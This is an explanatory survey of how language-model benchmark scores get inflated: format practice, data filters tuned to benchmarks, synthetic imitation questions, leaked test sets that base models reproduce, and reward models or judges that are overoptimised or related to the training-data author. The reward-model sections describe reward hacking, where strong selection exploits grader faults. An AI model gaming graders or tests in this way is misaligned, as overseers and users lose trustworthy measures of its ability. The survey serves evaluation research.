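The researchers then trained every model on the same data before testing it again. For MMLU they used about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice benchmarks, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics examples. Older models improved far more than newer ones, and the newer models' remaining advantage on each test was small and statistically insignificant.

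To test this explanation, researchers recreated the advantage by giving practice to copies of the older models and leaving the originals alone. The practised copies then led the originals by slightly more than the newer models had. This lead also disappeared when both groups received further practice.

Changing the question format helped to separate test preparation from knowledge. ARC, a set of school science questions, and HellaSwag, a test of common sense, usually present a question without listing the options, and the evaluator takes whichever answer the model rates as most likely. Newer models had no significant advantage on either test in this format. When the researchers listed the options and made the models pick one, as MMLU does, newer models showed an advantage about as large as the one on MMLU. When the researchers stopped listing the options in MMLU, the advantage there disappeared.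 Memorised MMLU answers would not explain the results on ARC and HellaSwag, so the newer models had probably become better at multiple-choice tests without knowing much more.

Giving all the models the same practice changed the rankings as well. Models moved by an average of 4.8 places on MMLU and 7.7 on GSM8K, and one moved 21 places. The Qwen 1.5 models had looked clearly better than the Llama 2 and Pythia models at the same computing power, but after practice all three families followed much the same trend. Practice also reduced the apparent progress since November 2023 in the best accuracy for a given amount of computing power to about a sixth of its original size.

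Low scores had been misleading too. Every Pythia model had scored no better than chance, so the larger ones looked no more capable than the small ones. Among older models generally, MMLU scores began to rise above chance only at about 10²² computing operations. After the models were trained on 64,000 practice examples, scores began to rise at about 6 × 10²⁰, roughly a seventeenth as many. Some of the sudden "emergence" of abilities in large models therefore depended on how well the models had been prepared for the test format.

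The newer models' advantage still has some value. Training an older model on hundreds of thousands of mathematics examples may teach it some real mathematics, so equal scores afterwards do not prove that the two models were equally able before. Someone who needs correct answers immediately may be better off with the newer model. The evidence for an inflated score is stronger on MMLU, where changing the format alone removed the advantage. The comparison by pretraining compute also leaves out the newer models' lower running costs. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 closely matched the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 after similar pretraining compute, and its smaller size makes it much cheaper to run.

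### Giving every model the same practice

The researchers' remedy was to train all models on the task before comparing them. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) tried the idea on 61 models and 24 benchmarks in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*. They trained each model separately on each benchmark's training set, producing 1,464 trained models, and then ran the tests.

Kendall's τ measures agreement between two benchmarks as the share of model pairs they rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. The average τ rose from 0.52 before practice to 0.76 after it. Leaving ties aside, this means that two benchmarks agreed on an average of about 76% of model pairs before practice and 88% after it. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Between the two mathematics benchmarks, τ rose from 0.55 to 0.84.

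The practice itself could have produced some of this agreement, if the same training procedure happened to suit the same models every time. To check, Zhang and colleagues measured how well the models predicted text written in 2025, after all of them had been released. For base models, the ranking on this measure before any practice agreed closely with the benchmark rankings after practice (average τ of 0.78), so the practice seems to have revealed differences that already existed. The average was only 0.51 for models that had already learned to follow instructions, for which predicting ordinary text is a poorer guide to their abilities.

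Models given equal practice learn a similar error, so the method can recover their ranking but cannot correct an inflated percentage. It also probably would not remove the advantage of a model that had memorised the test answers.

The method also changes the ranking to measure what Zhang and colleagues call "model potential", meaning how well a model can do after adaptation. A hospital that plans to train a model on its own records would want to know this. If it will use the model as supplied, it needs the ordinary score, which includes whatever the model gained from the developer's preparation. Zhang and colleagues recommend reporting both scores.

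Giving every model equal practice before testing could also reduce developers' incentive to prepare models for particular tests. *Leaderboard Incentives* treats a benchmark as a game between developers who can spend effort on raising their scores. It proves that current benchmarks produce a game with no Nash equilibrium, which means that at least one developer could always gain by changing strategy alone. If the evaluator tunes every model before testing, under mild conditions the game has exactly one equilibrium, in which the benchmark ranks the models by their underlying quality.

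The method takes more computation than an ordinary test and needs suitable training data, which many newer benchmarks do not supply. In *Test-Time RL Alignment Exposes Task Familiarity Artifacts in LLM Benchmarks*, Heckel notes that the results also vary with the data chosen, and proposes a form of reinforcement learning that starts from a single example. Selen Erkan of the company Aleph Alpha describes a version that needs less computation because it leaves the model unchanged and trains only ten small vectors placed in front of each question. This takes about a minute and a half for a model with 7 billion parameters.

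Outsiders still need a way to train the model, which some commercial developers do not make easy. Zhang and colleagues tested no model above 14 billion parameters. A developer may also have used private data to train its model for a task with little public data, and evaluators cannot train rival models the same way without access to the private data.

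## Pretraining text chosen for its likeness to benchmark questions

Web crawls hold far more text than developers want to train on, so they have to choose. Many train small models on different selections of pages and keep the selection whose model scores best on standard benchmarks. The selected text often resembles benchmark questions. Some developers also have a language model write practice questions in a benchmark's style, and sometimes the benchmark's own test questions get into the data. All three kinds of text can raise the score, but they differ in how much they help the model on other tasks.

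### Filters that benchmark scores helped to design

Two public datasets from June 2024 set the pattern for later filters. The first was FineWeb, 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of web text from the company Hugging Face. In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) describe training more than 70 models that differed only in their data and comparing them on eight benchmarks, including MMLU, ARC and HellaSwag. They devised 16 candidate rules for discarding poor pages, tested them by training models, and kept the three that improved the average score most.

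They then made a smaller dataset, FineWeb-Edu. They had the language model Llama 3 rate 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, trained a small classifier to predict those ratings, and ran it over all of FineWeb. After trying several cut-offs, they chose 3, which gave the best balance between knowledge benchmarks and others such as HellaSwag and kept fewer than a tenth of the tokens. A model trained on the remaining tokens scored 37% on MMLU and 57% on ARC, compared with 33% and 46% for one trained on FineWeb.

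The filter also changed the mix of subjects. FineWeb-Edu has a larger share of pages about education and history than FineWeb, and a smaller share about business, entertainment and travel. Models trained on FineWeb-Edu predicted Wikipedia and academic text better, but Reddit posts and ordinary web pages worse. The scores given to pages also contain an error that a model can learn. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) shows that rewriting a page in Wikipedia's style can raise its score enough to get it into the training data.

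The second dataset came out of DataComp-LM, a competition in designing training data. Participants filter the same pool of web text, train a model with a fixed recipe, and score it on 53 tasks. In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) ran 416 experiments, in which the details of the filter moved a model's MMLU score between 35% and 44%. The best filter was a simple classifier trained to distinguish ordinary web pages from two kinds of "good" text: OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of AI-written instructions and answers, and popular posts from Reddit's "Explain Like I'm Five" forum. Both consist largely of questions with clear answers. Human judgements of quality were of limited use for finding good data.

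Which dataset led to higher scores depended on the benchmark. According to *SmolLM2* (2025), a report on training a small language model, FineWeb-Edu produced higher scores on MMLU and ARC, while the DataComp-LM data did better on HellaSwag and CommonsenseQA, which both test common sense. The developers tested several mixtures and chose 60% FineWeb-Edu and 40% DataComp-LM.

In all these cases, developers used the scores to choose among a modest number of designs, much as with ImageNet. Choosing among so few gives a developer little chance to fit the data to individual test questions, but it pushes the data towards whatever raises benchmark scores.

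### Ranking web pages against benchmark questions

A method published in July 2025 replaces this trial and error with a direct search. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), a paper from Apple, calls it benchmark-targeted ranking, or BETR. It looks for web pages that resemble questions from the benchmarks' training sets, which benchmark makers publish alongside the test questions. It works as follows:

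1. Take a sample of 10 million documents, less than 0.1% of the pool.
2. Use an embedding model to turn each document and each of more than 14,000 benchmark questions into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar content get similar lists.
3. For each benchmark question, rank the sampled documents by similarity. Score each document by the best rank it gets from any question.
4. Train a small, fast classifier to tell the top 10% of these documents from the rest.
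5. Run the classifier over the whole pool and keep the highest-scoring documents, up to 10% of all tokens.

Because only the best rank counts, a page about tides can score well by matching a single question about tides, even if it is unlike every other question. Models trained on pages with one very good match averaged 62.2% on ten benchmarks, compared with 58.2% for models trained on pages with high average similarity to all the questions. To reach the top 10%, a page had to be among roughly the 200 closest to at least one question. The selected pages were far from copies, as the similarity between a top page and its best-matching question was typically about 0.5, on a scale where identical texts score 1.

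The classifier in step 4 put about 75% of documents in the right group. A larger language model classified 82% correctly, but using it to select documents did not produce better training data. The paper does not explain why.

The researchers trained more than 500 models of different sizes to estimate how much computing power models needed to reach the same benchmark score on each dataset. When BETR targeted the ten benchmarks used for evaluation, models trained on text chosen by the DataComp-LM filter needed 1.8 times as much computing power as models trained on BETR's selection from one pool of web text, and 2.5 times as much for another pool. Models trained on unfiltered text needed 4.7 times as much for both. The differences look smaller as scores. In the first pool, a model with 7 billion parameters averaged 63.3% when trained on unfiltered text, 64.8% with the DataComp-LM filter and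 66.5% with BETR.

Compared with unfiltered text, BETR reduced the computing power needed to reach a given score tenfold on ARC-Easy, a set of easier school science questions, but less than twofold on WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can tell whom or what a word in a sentence refers to. The researchers suggest that selection helps most when the necessary knowledge is concentrated in particular documents.

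The best cut-off also depended on the size of the training run. The researchers fitted this formula:

F = 4 × 10⁻⁵ × C^0.25

F is the percentage of tokens to keep and C is the number of computing operations used in training. The formula gives 4% at 10²⁰ operations and about 13% at 10²², so each tenfold increase in C raises F by a factor of about 1.8. The best selection is therefore narrow for small models and more varied for large ones. If the trend continued, the best filter would keep everything at about 4 × 10²⁵ operations, but the experiments stopped far below that, and the researchers warn that another formula might fit better there. Strict filtering can also leave too little text. The top 10% of one pool came to only 630 billion tokens, and developers commonly train on 15 trillion or more.

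### When the targets and the tests are different benchmarks

The researchers also kept the target benchmarks separate from the evaluation benchmarks, with the ten standard benchmarks in one group and 39 different ones in the other. The averages below are for models with 7 billion parameters.

| How the data was selected | Score on the 10 standard benchmarks | Score on the 39 others |
|---|---|---|
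| BETR, targeting the 10 | 66.5 | 44.2 |
| BETR, targeting the 39 | 65.0 | 46.4 |
| DataComp-LM filter | 64.8 | 46.3 |

The model trained on text chosen for its likeness to the ten standard benchmarks ranked first on those benchmarks and last on the others. Compared with the DataComp-LM filter, it scored 1.7 points higher on the ten and 2.1 points lower on the rest, even though the ten cover school science, general knowledge, common sense and language. Something similar happened when teachers shifted lessons towards tested topics.

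The gain on the ten benchmarks shows that the model had become better at new questions of those kinds, but it does not show that the model was better in general. Leaked test questions explain almost none of the gain. The researchers removed text from this pool that overlapped with the test questions, and in a separate comparison the removal lowered the average only from 62.5% to 62.3%. Selecting pages by their likeness to the test questions, instead of the training questions, made a difference of just 0.1 points.

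The size of the loss on the other 39 benchmarks is less certain. They came from the DataComp-LM suite, which Li and colleagues had used to judge their own filters, so the DataComp-LM filter may have had an advantage. BETR's 46.4 may also be too high, because for that run the researchers targeted all available questions from the 39 benchmarks, including test questions.

The opposite comparison, with the 39 as targets and the ten as the test, is cleaner. BETR still slightly outscored the DataComp-LM filter, so likeness to a wide range of questions does help on unfamiliar ones. The benefit needed variety, since going from one target benchmark to five didn't improve scores on the ten, but adding more did.

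The danger is clearest when selection targets a single benchmark. In smaller training runs, pages chosen for their likeness to HellaSwag gave the best HellaSwag score of any selection, 61.5%, but only 28.7% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. Pages chosen for MMLU raised the MMLU score to 53.0% and lowered the HellaSwag score to 50.8%.

### Whether to state the target openly

The BETR researchers argue that every method of choosing data has a target, even if nobody has written it down. Nobody can rank a mathematical proof, a poem and a news article by quality without knowing what the text is for. Developers try out different ideas of quality and keep the ones that raise benchmark scores. They chose the examples of good text behind the DataComp-LM filter this way. On this view, BETR makes an existing choice explicit, so people can examine the list of targets and widen it.

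They add that BETR only speeds up the usual process and so shows where it leads. The evidence for this is weaker. Models trained on data from the DataComp-LM filter scored almost as well on the 39 benchmarks as models trained on data BETR selected to match them, so years of indirect tuning had not yet caused the loss that targeting the ten did. Explicit targeting also makes selection much stronger than a developer can achieve by testing a few collections of "good" text by hand, because it can select the pages closest to each of thousands of questions.

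In *Gaperon*, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) trained a family of French-English models on web text chosen for accuracy, clarity, grammar and usefulness to a general reader, with no special weight on educational value. A language model acting as judge tended to rate the models' writing above that of comparable models, but they did worse on benchmarks. The model with 8 billion parameters averaged 68% on English benchmarks, against 78% for OLMo-2, an open model of similar size.

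This suggests that the benchmarks and the judge measure different things, but it does not prove that the filter caused the difference. OLMo-2 had trained on more text, and Godey and colleagues list other possible causes, including their software and the later stages of training. The model judge may also have preferences that human readers do not share.

### Practice questions written to imitate a benchmark

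A developer can also have a language model write suitable pages instead of searching for them. In *Synthetic Data and the Rise of Spiky Intelligence*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Thankaraj, Abbas and colleagues studied synthetic text that closely resembles a benchmark but contains none of its test questions. Many researchers call the use of such text "benchmaxxing". Standard decontamination looks for copies and near-copies of test questions, so it mostly leaves this text in place.

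Their measure, the Inflation Score, compares accuracy on the benchmark with accuracy on a held-out set of questions that require the same ability. It records how much the extra training data widens the gap between the two:

Inflation Score = (B₁ − H₁) − (B₀ − H₀)

B is accuracy on the benchmark and H is accuracy on the held-out questions. The subscript 1 marks a model trained with the synthetic data, and 0 marks one trained without it.

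In an invented example, a model gets 50% on the benchmark and 48% on the held-out questions without the synthetic data, and 70% and 55% with it. The benchmark score rose by 20 points, but the held-out score rose by only 7. The gap between them grew from 2 points to 15, so the Inflation Score is 13. Subtracting the original gap keeps a small difference in difficulty between the two sets from counting as inflation.

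Thankaraj and colleagues found that synthetic text of this kind can inflate a score as much as training on the test set. A developer can therefore keep every test question out of the data and still get a score that is no more informative than if the questions had leaked.

The result depends on a good held-out set. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) suggests that unused questions from the same benchmark may not be different enough from the used ones. When its researchers trained models on reworded versions of some test questions, the models also improved on other questions from the benchmark that had not appeared in training, even reworded. If a formatting trick works on both sets, both scores rise and the Inflation Score does not detect it. Koretz, Linn and colleagues had the same problem with new questions in the style of their school district's official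 test. Reworded test questions are also common in practice. The soft-contamination researchers found questions with the same meaning in training data for 78% of the problems they checked from CodeForces, a programming competition site.

Thankaraj and colleagues tested whether the skill carried over to other settings by rewriting the word problems in GSM8K. Their version, Factory-GSM, keeps the structure of each solution but changes the story. A problem about a farmer selling eggs, for instance, could become one about a factory shipping parts. Models that had trained on GSM8K-like synthetic text did substantially worse on the rewritten problems. Apparently they had learned cues from GSM8K's usual wording and situations, in addition to whatever mathematics they had picked up. Such training could explain part of newer models' advantage on GSM8K in the study by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues.

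Thankaraj and colleagues also looked for a way to detect such text before training. A common method turns documents into embeddings and flags those whose content is close to a test question. The researchers found that comparing gradients worked better, though imperfectly. A gradient describes how training on a text would change each of a model's parameters. If many documents would change the model in nearly the same way as the benchmark's questions, the data probably trains the model for that benchmark in particular.

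*Synthetic Mixed Training* (2026) suggests why gradients can mislead. It compared the gradients of question-and-answer sets on two unrelated subjects and found a similarity of at least 0.94, where 1 is the maximum. Questions and ordinary documents about the same subject had a similarity of no more than 0.26. Form mattered far more than topic, so a detector based on gradients might flag useful teaching material merely because it consists of questions and answers.

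In an audit of 46 models with publicly available parameters, Thankaraj and colleagues found patterns like those in their experiments, so the problem probably also occurs outside the laboratory. But outsiders cannot see the training data for most such models, and they cannot tell from an unexpected gap between two tests which text produced it.

### Why filters favour leaked questions

Test questions also get into training data directly. People copy them to quiz sites, code repositories and forums, and a filter can then increase their share without anyone intending it. A leaked question typically appears with its answer and a short explanation, which is the kind of text the DataComp-LM classifier rates highly. Comparing datasets by benchmark score adds to the effect, because a dataset with more leaked answers tends to score higher. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative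 Evaluations* (2026) confirmed the link between leaked answers and higher scores by adding copies of a mathematics test set to the pretraining data of small models. The models' scores on that test rose with the number of copies and with model size.

Godey and colleagues tested the filters by hiding 35 benchmark questions, with their answers, among 99,965 web documents and having four classifiers rank the whole collection. The DataComp-LM classifier placed every question from MMLU and GSM8K in the top 5%. FineWeb-Edu's classifier also tended to rank benchmark questions highly, but the one Godey and colleagues built for general quality did not noticeably favour them.

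Choosing text for its likeness to benchmark questions can make leaked questions much more common in the training data. Suppose a pool of 1 billion documents contains 100 leaked questions, and a developer selects 50 million documents for training. A random selection would include about five of the questions. A filter that ranks all 100 in the top 5% would include every one, or 20 times as many. The increase may be smaller in practice, because web pages usually surround a question with other text that affects the ranking.

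Godey and colleagues then searched the training data of two generations of the open model OLMo. They found the exact text of 1% of MMLU's questions in the data for OLMo-1 and 24% in the data for OLMo-2, which included text selected by the DataComp-LM classifier. Some matches are harmless, such as the question "Which of the following statements is true?" The two datasets also differ in other ways, so the classifier may not explain the whole increase.

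It is also unclear how much OLMo-2 benefited from the leaked questions. It scored 6.2 points higher on the MMLU questions found in its training data than on the others, but models from other developers showed similar gaps, including 6.4 points for EuroLLM and 8.4 for Llama 3.1. Those models may have been trained on the same leaked questions from elsewhere on the web, or the questions may be easier.

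Leaked benchmark questions don't explain all of the gains from filtering. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) checked 36,934 questions, mainly about common sense and school science, against DataComp-LM data and found overlapping text for only 161. Models trained on text chosen by the paper's own filter scored 3.11 points higher than models trained on randomly chosen text. The advantage was 3.16 points without the overlapping questions, and it remained after the researchers cleaned the training data and retrained the models.

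Developers have little reason to remove leaks when their competitors do not. Godey and colleagues admit that they chose not to clean their own data partly because they would be comparing their models with others whose data had not been thoroughly cleaned. They argue that whether developers intend to train on test questions matters less than whether the research community rewards them for it.

They also deliberately trained some models on test sets and disclosed it. Adding the test sets late in training helped less than they expected. Test questions had to make up 16% of the final training mix before their 8-billion-parameter model matched the average score of Qwen-2-7B, a model of similar size. The coherence, style and originality of its writing declined moderately.

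More surprisingly, its score on CareQA, a medical benchmark left out of the training mix, rose from 39% to 56%. Training on one set of test questions can evidently teach a model knowledge or exam technique that helps on another. Testing on a newly chosen benchmark may therefore fail to reveal contamination if that benchmark resembles the leaked ones.

### Base models that reproduce whole test sets

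Stronger evidence of test leakage comes from text that a model could hardly have produced without seeing the test. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, November 2026) reports such evidence for several recent models. It discusses coding agents that recalled hidden test rules, but its clearest results are for base models.

An evaluator usually gives a base model a few solved examples followed by a test question, then stops it once it has answered. Qin and colleagues let the models keep generating up to a fixed length limit. A base model normally goes on to produce more questions in the same format, and the researchers checked whether these came from the benchmark's test set. They did not count copies of the question or solved examples in the prompt, since the model could have repeated those without having seen them in training.

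To count as a match, the model had to reproduce the complete question, all its answer options or accompanying text, and the reference answer, with differences allowed only in spacing and capitalization. For programming problems, it had to reproduce the benchmark's own solution, and a different working program did not count.

The researchers tested four base models on 20 benchmarks. The table gives the percentage of test questions that each model reproduced in full, for the nine benchmarks where at least one model reproduced more than 5%.

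| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Hy3-preview | MiMo-V2.5 | ERNIE-5.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (short programs) | 9.1 | 6.7 | 73.8 | 96.3 |
| OpenBookQA (basic science) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 85.4 |
| GSM8K (word problems) | 0.8 | 5.1 | 4.4 | 80.1 |
| GPQA-Main (graduate science) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 34.6 |
| WinoGrande (sentence meaning) | 12.7 | 12.6 | 13.8 | 14.4 |
| MBPP (short programs) | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 9.2 |
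| MBPP+ (MBPP with more tests) | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 7.4 |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | below 0.1 | below 0.1 | 0.5 | 6.9 |
| HumanEval+ (HumanEval with more tests) | 2.4 | 2.4 | 7.9 | 6.1 |

On the other 11 benchmarks, no model reproduced as much as 4% of the questions.

The WinoGrande figures are not evidence of a leak, because a model can produce the second sentence of a WinoGrande pair from the first. The two sentences differ by one word and have opposite answers. All four models produced the second sentence about equally often.

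The rest is hard to explain without exposure to the test. After answering one HumanEval problem, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, wrote out the next four in their original order with the official solutions. It also repeated a misspelling from the benchmark, "examble". In one OpenBookQA trial, 14 of the next 15 questions it produced matched the benchmark completely.

The method can miss leaks because a model may not reproduce a question it trained on, and because the strict rule excludes partial matches. HumanEval+, for example, uses the same questions as HumanEval but has its own reference solutions. ERNIE reproduced 99% of the questions but only 6% together with the HumanEval+ solution. Qin and colleagues therefore caution that a zero result does not prove the training data was clean.

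The matches also don't show how the test questions got into the training data. The ability to reproduce them in order suggests that the data contained copies of whole test sets, not just scattered quotations. But the test sets are public files, so a crawler could have collected them by accident, and the kind of filter Godey and colleagues tested could have kept them. A developer could equally have added them on purpose.

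### Scores after marking leaked questions wrong

Qin and colleagues calculated an "Anti-Hack" score to estimate how much the leaks contributed to each model's results. They ran the benchmarks as usual, then marked every leaked question wrong but kept it in the total. The table gives averages over the 20 benchmarks. The last column uses a looser rule that counts reproducing the question without its answer as a leak.

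| Base model | Original score | Anti-Hack, strict rule | Anti-Hack, question only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash (Baidu) | 85.17 | 68.55 | 60.93 |
| MiMo-V2.5 (Xiaomi) | 80.01 | 75.03 | 71.06 |
| Hy3-preview (Tencent) | 79.86 | 78.55 | 76.41 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (DeepSeek) | 77.95 | 76.48 | 74.45 |

ERNIE fell from first place to last under either rule. MiMo's loss under the strict rule came mostly from HumanEval, where its score dropped from 98.78 to 25.76. DeepSeek and Hy3 lost little, and more than a third of what they lost came from the WinoGrande matches that do not indicate leaks.

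The Anti-Hack score counts only the points a model earned on questions it did not reproduce. It understates ability, because a model that has memorised an answer might have been able to work it out anyway. ERNIE reproduced 85.4% of OpenBookQA, so its Anti-Hack score there could not have been higher than 14.6%.

The published figures allow another estimate, ERNIE's accuracy on only those questions that it did not reproduce in full:

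| Benchmark | ERNIE, original score | ERNIE, Anti-Hack score | ERNIE, accuracy on questions not reproduced | Best original score among the other three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 98.6 | 14.2 | about 97 | 95.8 |
| GSM8K | 91.2 | 17.2 | about 87 | 85.3 |
| GPQA-Main | 59.2 | 32.8 | about 50 | 50.9 |

On these three benchmarks, ERNIE looks roughly level with the best of its rivals. The clearest sign of inflation is on GPQA, where it got about 76% of the reproduced questions right and about 50% of the rest. Even the lower figure may be too high, since ERNIE could have trained on some of the remaining questions without reproducing them. The two groups of questions may also differ in difficulty. ERNIE's original average was probably inflated, but its fall to last place does not show that it is the weakest of the four models. Finding out would take new questions that none of the four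 could have trained on.

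## Graders that pick the training answers and then mark the finished model

A model's score can be inflated even if the model has never seen a test question. This can happen when a developer uses the same grader, or two closely related ones, to pick the training answers and to mark the finished model. In post-training, the grader may be a reward model, a model judge or a rubric (a list of marking criteria).

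People are the obvious choice for an independent check, but tracking quality as selection gets stronger would take a huge number of human ratings.

### How quality changes as selection gets stronger

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided the cost of human labels by using a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They treated the scores of this "gold" grader as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and kept a tenth of them for testing. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They then selected answers with a proxy and checked them with the gold grader. This setup copies normal practice, in which people label some answers and a reward model learns from those labels to score others.

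As selection got stronger, the gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Gao and colleagues call this overoptimisation.

To describe the curve, they needed a measure of how far selection moves a model's answers away from what it would normally write. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities of answers before and after selection. For best-of-n, it depends only on n:

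KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

With d = √KL, this formula fitted the results:

gold score = d(α − βd)

The score is 0 at n = 1, where there is no selection. α controls how fast quality rises at first, and β controls how quickly the losses build up. Both depend on the proxy. The table uses the illustrative values α = 1 and β = 0.25.

| Answers sampled (n) | KL | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
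| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

In this example, the first 16 samples give 90% of the possible gain. Quality peaks near n = 147, where d = α/2β. It then falls so far that the answer picked from 60,000 is hardly better than the one picked from four. The proxy score rises roughly in line with d, so a developer who saw only that score would conclude that 60,000 samples gave the best result.

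Gao and colleagues chose the formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted what happened up to n = 60,000. For reinforcement learning, a slightly different formula fitted better:

gold score = d(α − β log d)

Reinforcement learning moved the model much further from its starting point for the same gain, so KL divergence, which measures that distance, is a poor way to compare the two methods. The methods looked more alike at equal proxy scores, and reinforcement learning reached the higher peak gold score.

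The S = V + E model with normal, independent errors doesn't explain the fall, because quality never falls in it. Gao and colleagues derive the same result. They attribute the fall mainly to strong selection finding answers unlike those the proxy learned from, where its scores are less reliable. For example, if longer answers were usually better in its training pairs, the proxy may keep rewarding length when more words no longer help.

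Using larger proxies or training them on more data raised gold scores and reduced overoptimisation. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger answering model started with a higher score and gained less, but the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same as for a smaller model. Penalising the model for moving away from its starting point had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their training settings.

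They also calculate that, under simplifying assumptions, splitting reinforcement learning into k stages and retraining the proxy on fresh labels at each one would raise the final gold score by β · d · log k. Retraining would reduce the losses from unfamiliar answers but not those from ordinary noise in the proxy.

The main limitation is that the gold grader had the same basic design as the proxies. Answers that exploited a fault common to both graders would score well with each, so the gap between a proxy and human judgement could be larger than the experiment measured. Gao and colleagues also thought their models were too weak to manipulate a grader deliberately, and they advised caution in applying the curves to stronger ones.

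### When a more accurate grader trains a worse model

Later experiments found the same problem in other settings. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026), three reward models each picked the best of up to 405 answers to 1,000 prompts. The standard reward model scored its own picks higher than the other two scored theirs, but a separate gold model scored those picks the lowest, so anyone comparing the reward models by their own scores would have chosen the worst one.

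*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a model on preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. When GPT-4 judged the results, the formula for reinforcement learning fitted these methods too. Correcting for answer length did not stop the overoptimisation and may have made it worse, so removing one known fault from a grader may not be enough.

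Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that proxies with equal accuracy on held-out comparisons hold up equally well under strong selection. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) gives reason to doubt that accuracy is a good guide to how well a proxy holds up. The study used short stories, for which there is no correct answer. Its gold evaluator was a 32-billion-parameter model trained on pairs of Reddit stories to predict which had more votes. It agreed with the votes on 79% of new pairs. The researchers then used its choices as labels to train smaller judges, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. "Thinking" judges wrote out their reasoning before choosing a story, and "Answer-Only" judges just chose.

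The Thinking judges agreed with the gold evaluator more often at every size. Raychev and colleagues then used each judge to train a story-writing model. At every step, the model wrote new pairs of stories, the judge chose one from each pair, and the model learned from those choices. In seven of eight matched comparisons, the model trained with the Answer-Only judge reached a higher peak score from the gold evaluator.

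Training had raised the accuracy of a 4-billion-parameter Thinking judge from 60.0% to 83.2%. In one run, the story writer trained with this judge climbed to a gold rating of 803 on the Elo scale, which summarises wins and losses in paired comparisons, then dropped to 501 by step 460. A writer trained with the original judge never came near 803 but stood at 542 at the same step, so the more accurate judge was more useful for a short run and slightly worse for a long one.

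A judge's accuracy on stories by people is weak evidence of how it will judge the stories a model writes after hundreds of updates. The judge's errors also matter more on the pairs that the model learns more from.

The comparison between the two kinds of judge is less certain than the decline within a run. The judges differed in training method as well as format. The gold evaluator was also an Answer-Only model, trained the same way as the Answer-Only judges, so they may have shared its faults. That would make the writers they trained look better than they were. A small follow-up with a different judge was inconclusive.

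### Judges related to the model that wrote the training data

A developer can use a different grader for the final test and still not get an independent result. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, studied what happens when the judge has a connection to the model that wrote the training answers. They distinguish three kinds of relatedness:

- Same model: one model writes the training answers and later judges the student that learned from them.
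- Inheritance: developers made one of the two from the other, either by further training or by training on its output.
- Same family: the two are different versions or sizes from one developer's series, such as GPT.

In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each wrote answers to the same 30,000 prompts. Li and colleagues trained a separate copy of a student model on each set of answers, then had the same three models judge the students against each other on two benchmarks, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0. They chose students with no earlier instruction training because such training might have brought in another model's style.

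Their measure compares two judges. For each student, take its win rate from the judge that wrote its training answers (W_own) and from the other judge (W_other):

A = (W_own + W_other) / 2

advantage = (W_own − A) / A

The preference leakage score is the average advantage of the two students. Suppose GPT-4o gives its own student a 60% win rate over Gemini's student, and Gemini gives its own student a 60% win rate over GPT-4o's. Each student then wins 60% under one judge and 40% under the other, for an average of 50%. Each student's 60% under its own judge is a fifth higher than that average, so the score is 20%.

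| Judges compared | Mistral 7B as student | Qwen 2.5 14B as student |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

At a score of 23.6%, two evenly matched students would each win about 62% of comparisons under their own judge and 38% under the other, an effect that could easily reverse a ranking.

Li and colleagues varied the relationship between the judge and the data generator, using the Mistral student and the GPT-4o and Gemini data. When an intermediate model learned from the judge's answers and then wrote the data for a new student, the score was still 19.3% with the same prompts and 22.3% with different ones. The score was 8.9% for judges from the same series as the data generator and 2.8% for older models from the same family, such as GPT-3.5 judging GPT-4o's student. Mixing in other data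 reduced the effect proportionally, with no threshold below which it disappeared.

The score also depended on how the students learned. It was 23.6% when they copied the judge's answers, but only 5.2% when they learned from the judge's choices between pairs of answers from elsewhere. This suggests that a judge's habits pass to a student more easily through the judge's writing than through its choices. But the comparison covers only one round of training, and Gao and colleagues' curves show that errors in a grader's choices can do more harm as selection gets stronger.

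Part of the effect comes from style and formatting. Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the students' answers, removing one feature at a time but keeping the meaning. For GPT-4o and Gemini, removing style cut the score from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing formatting cut it to 9.8%. The judges could not reliably recognise their own students' answers when asked, although a small classifier could tell the three students apart 82% of the time. A judge can therefore favour familiar features without identifying where they came from.

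The score detects only disagreement between two judges, so the near-zero result for GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 does not show that those judges are fair. If both rate the same style higher than people do, they can favour the same student and still get a score of zero.

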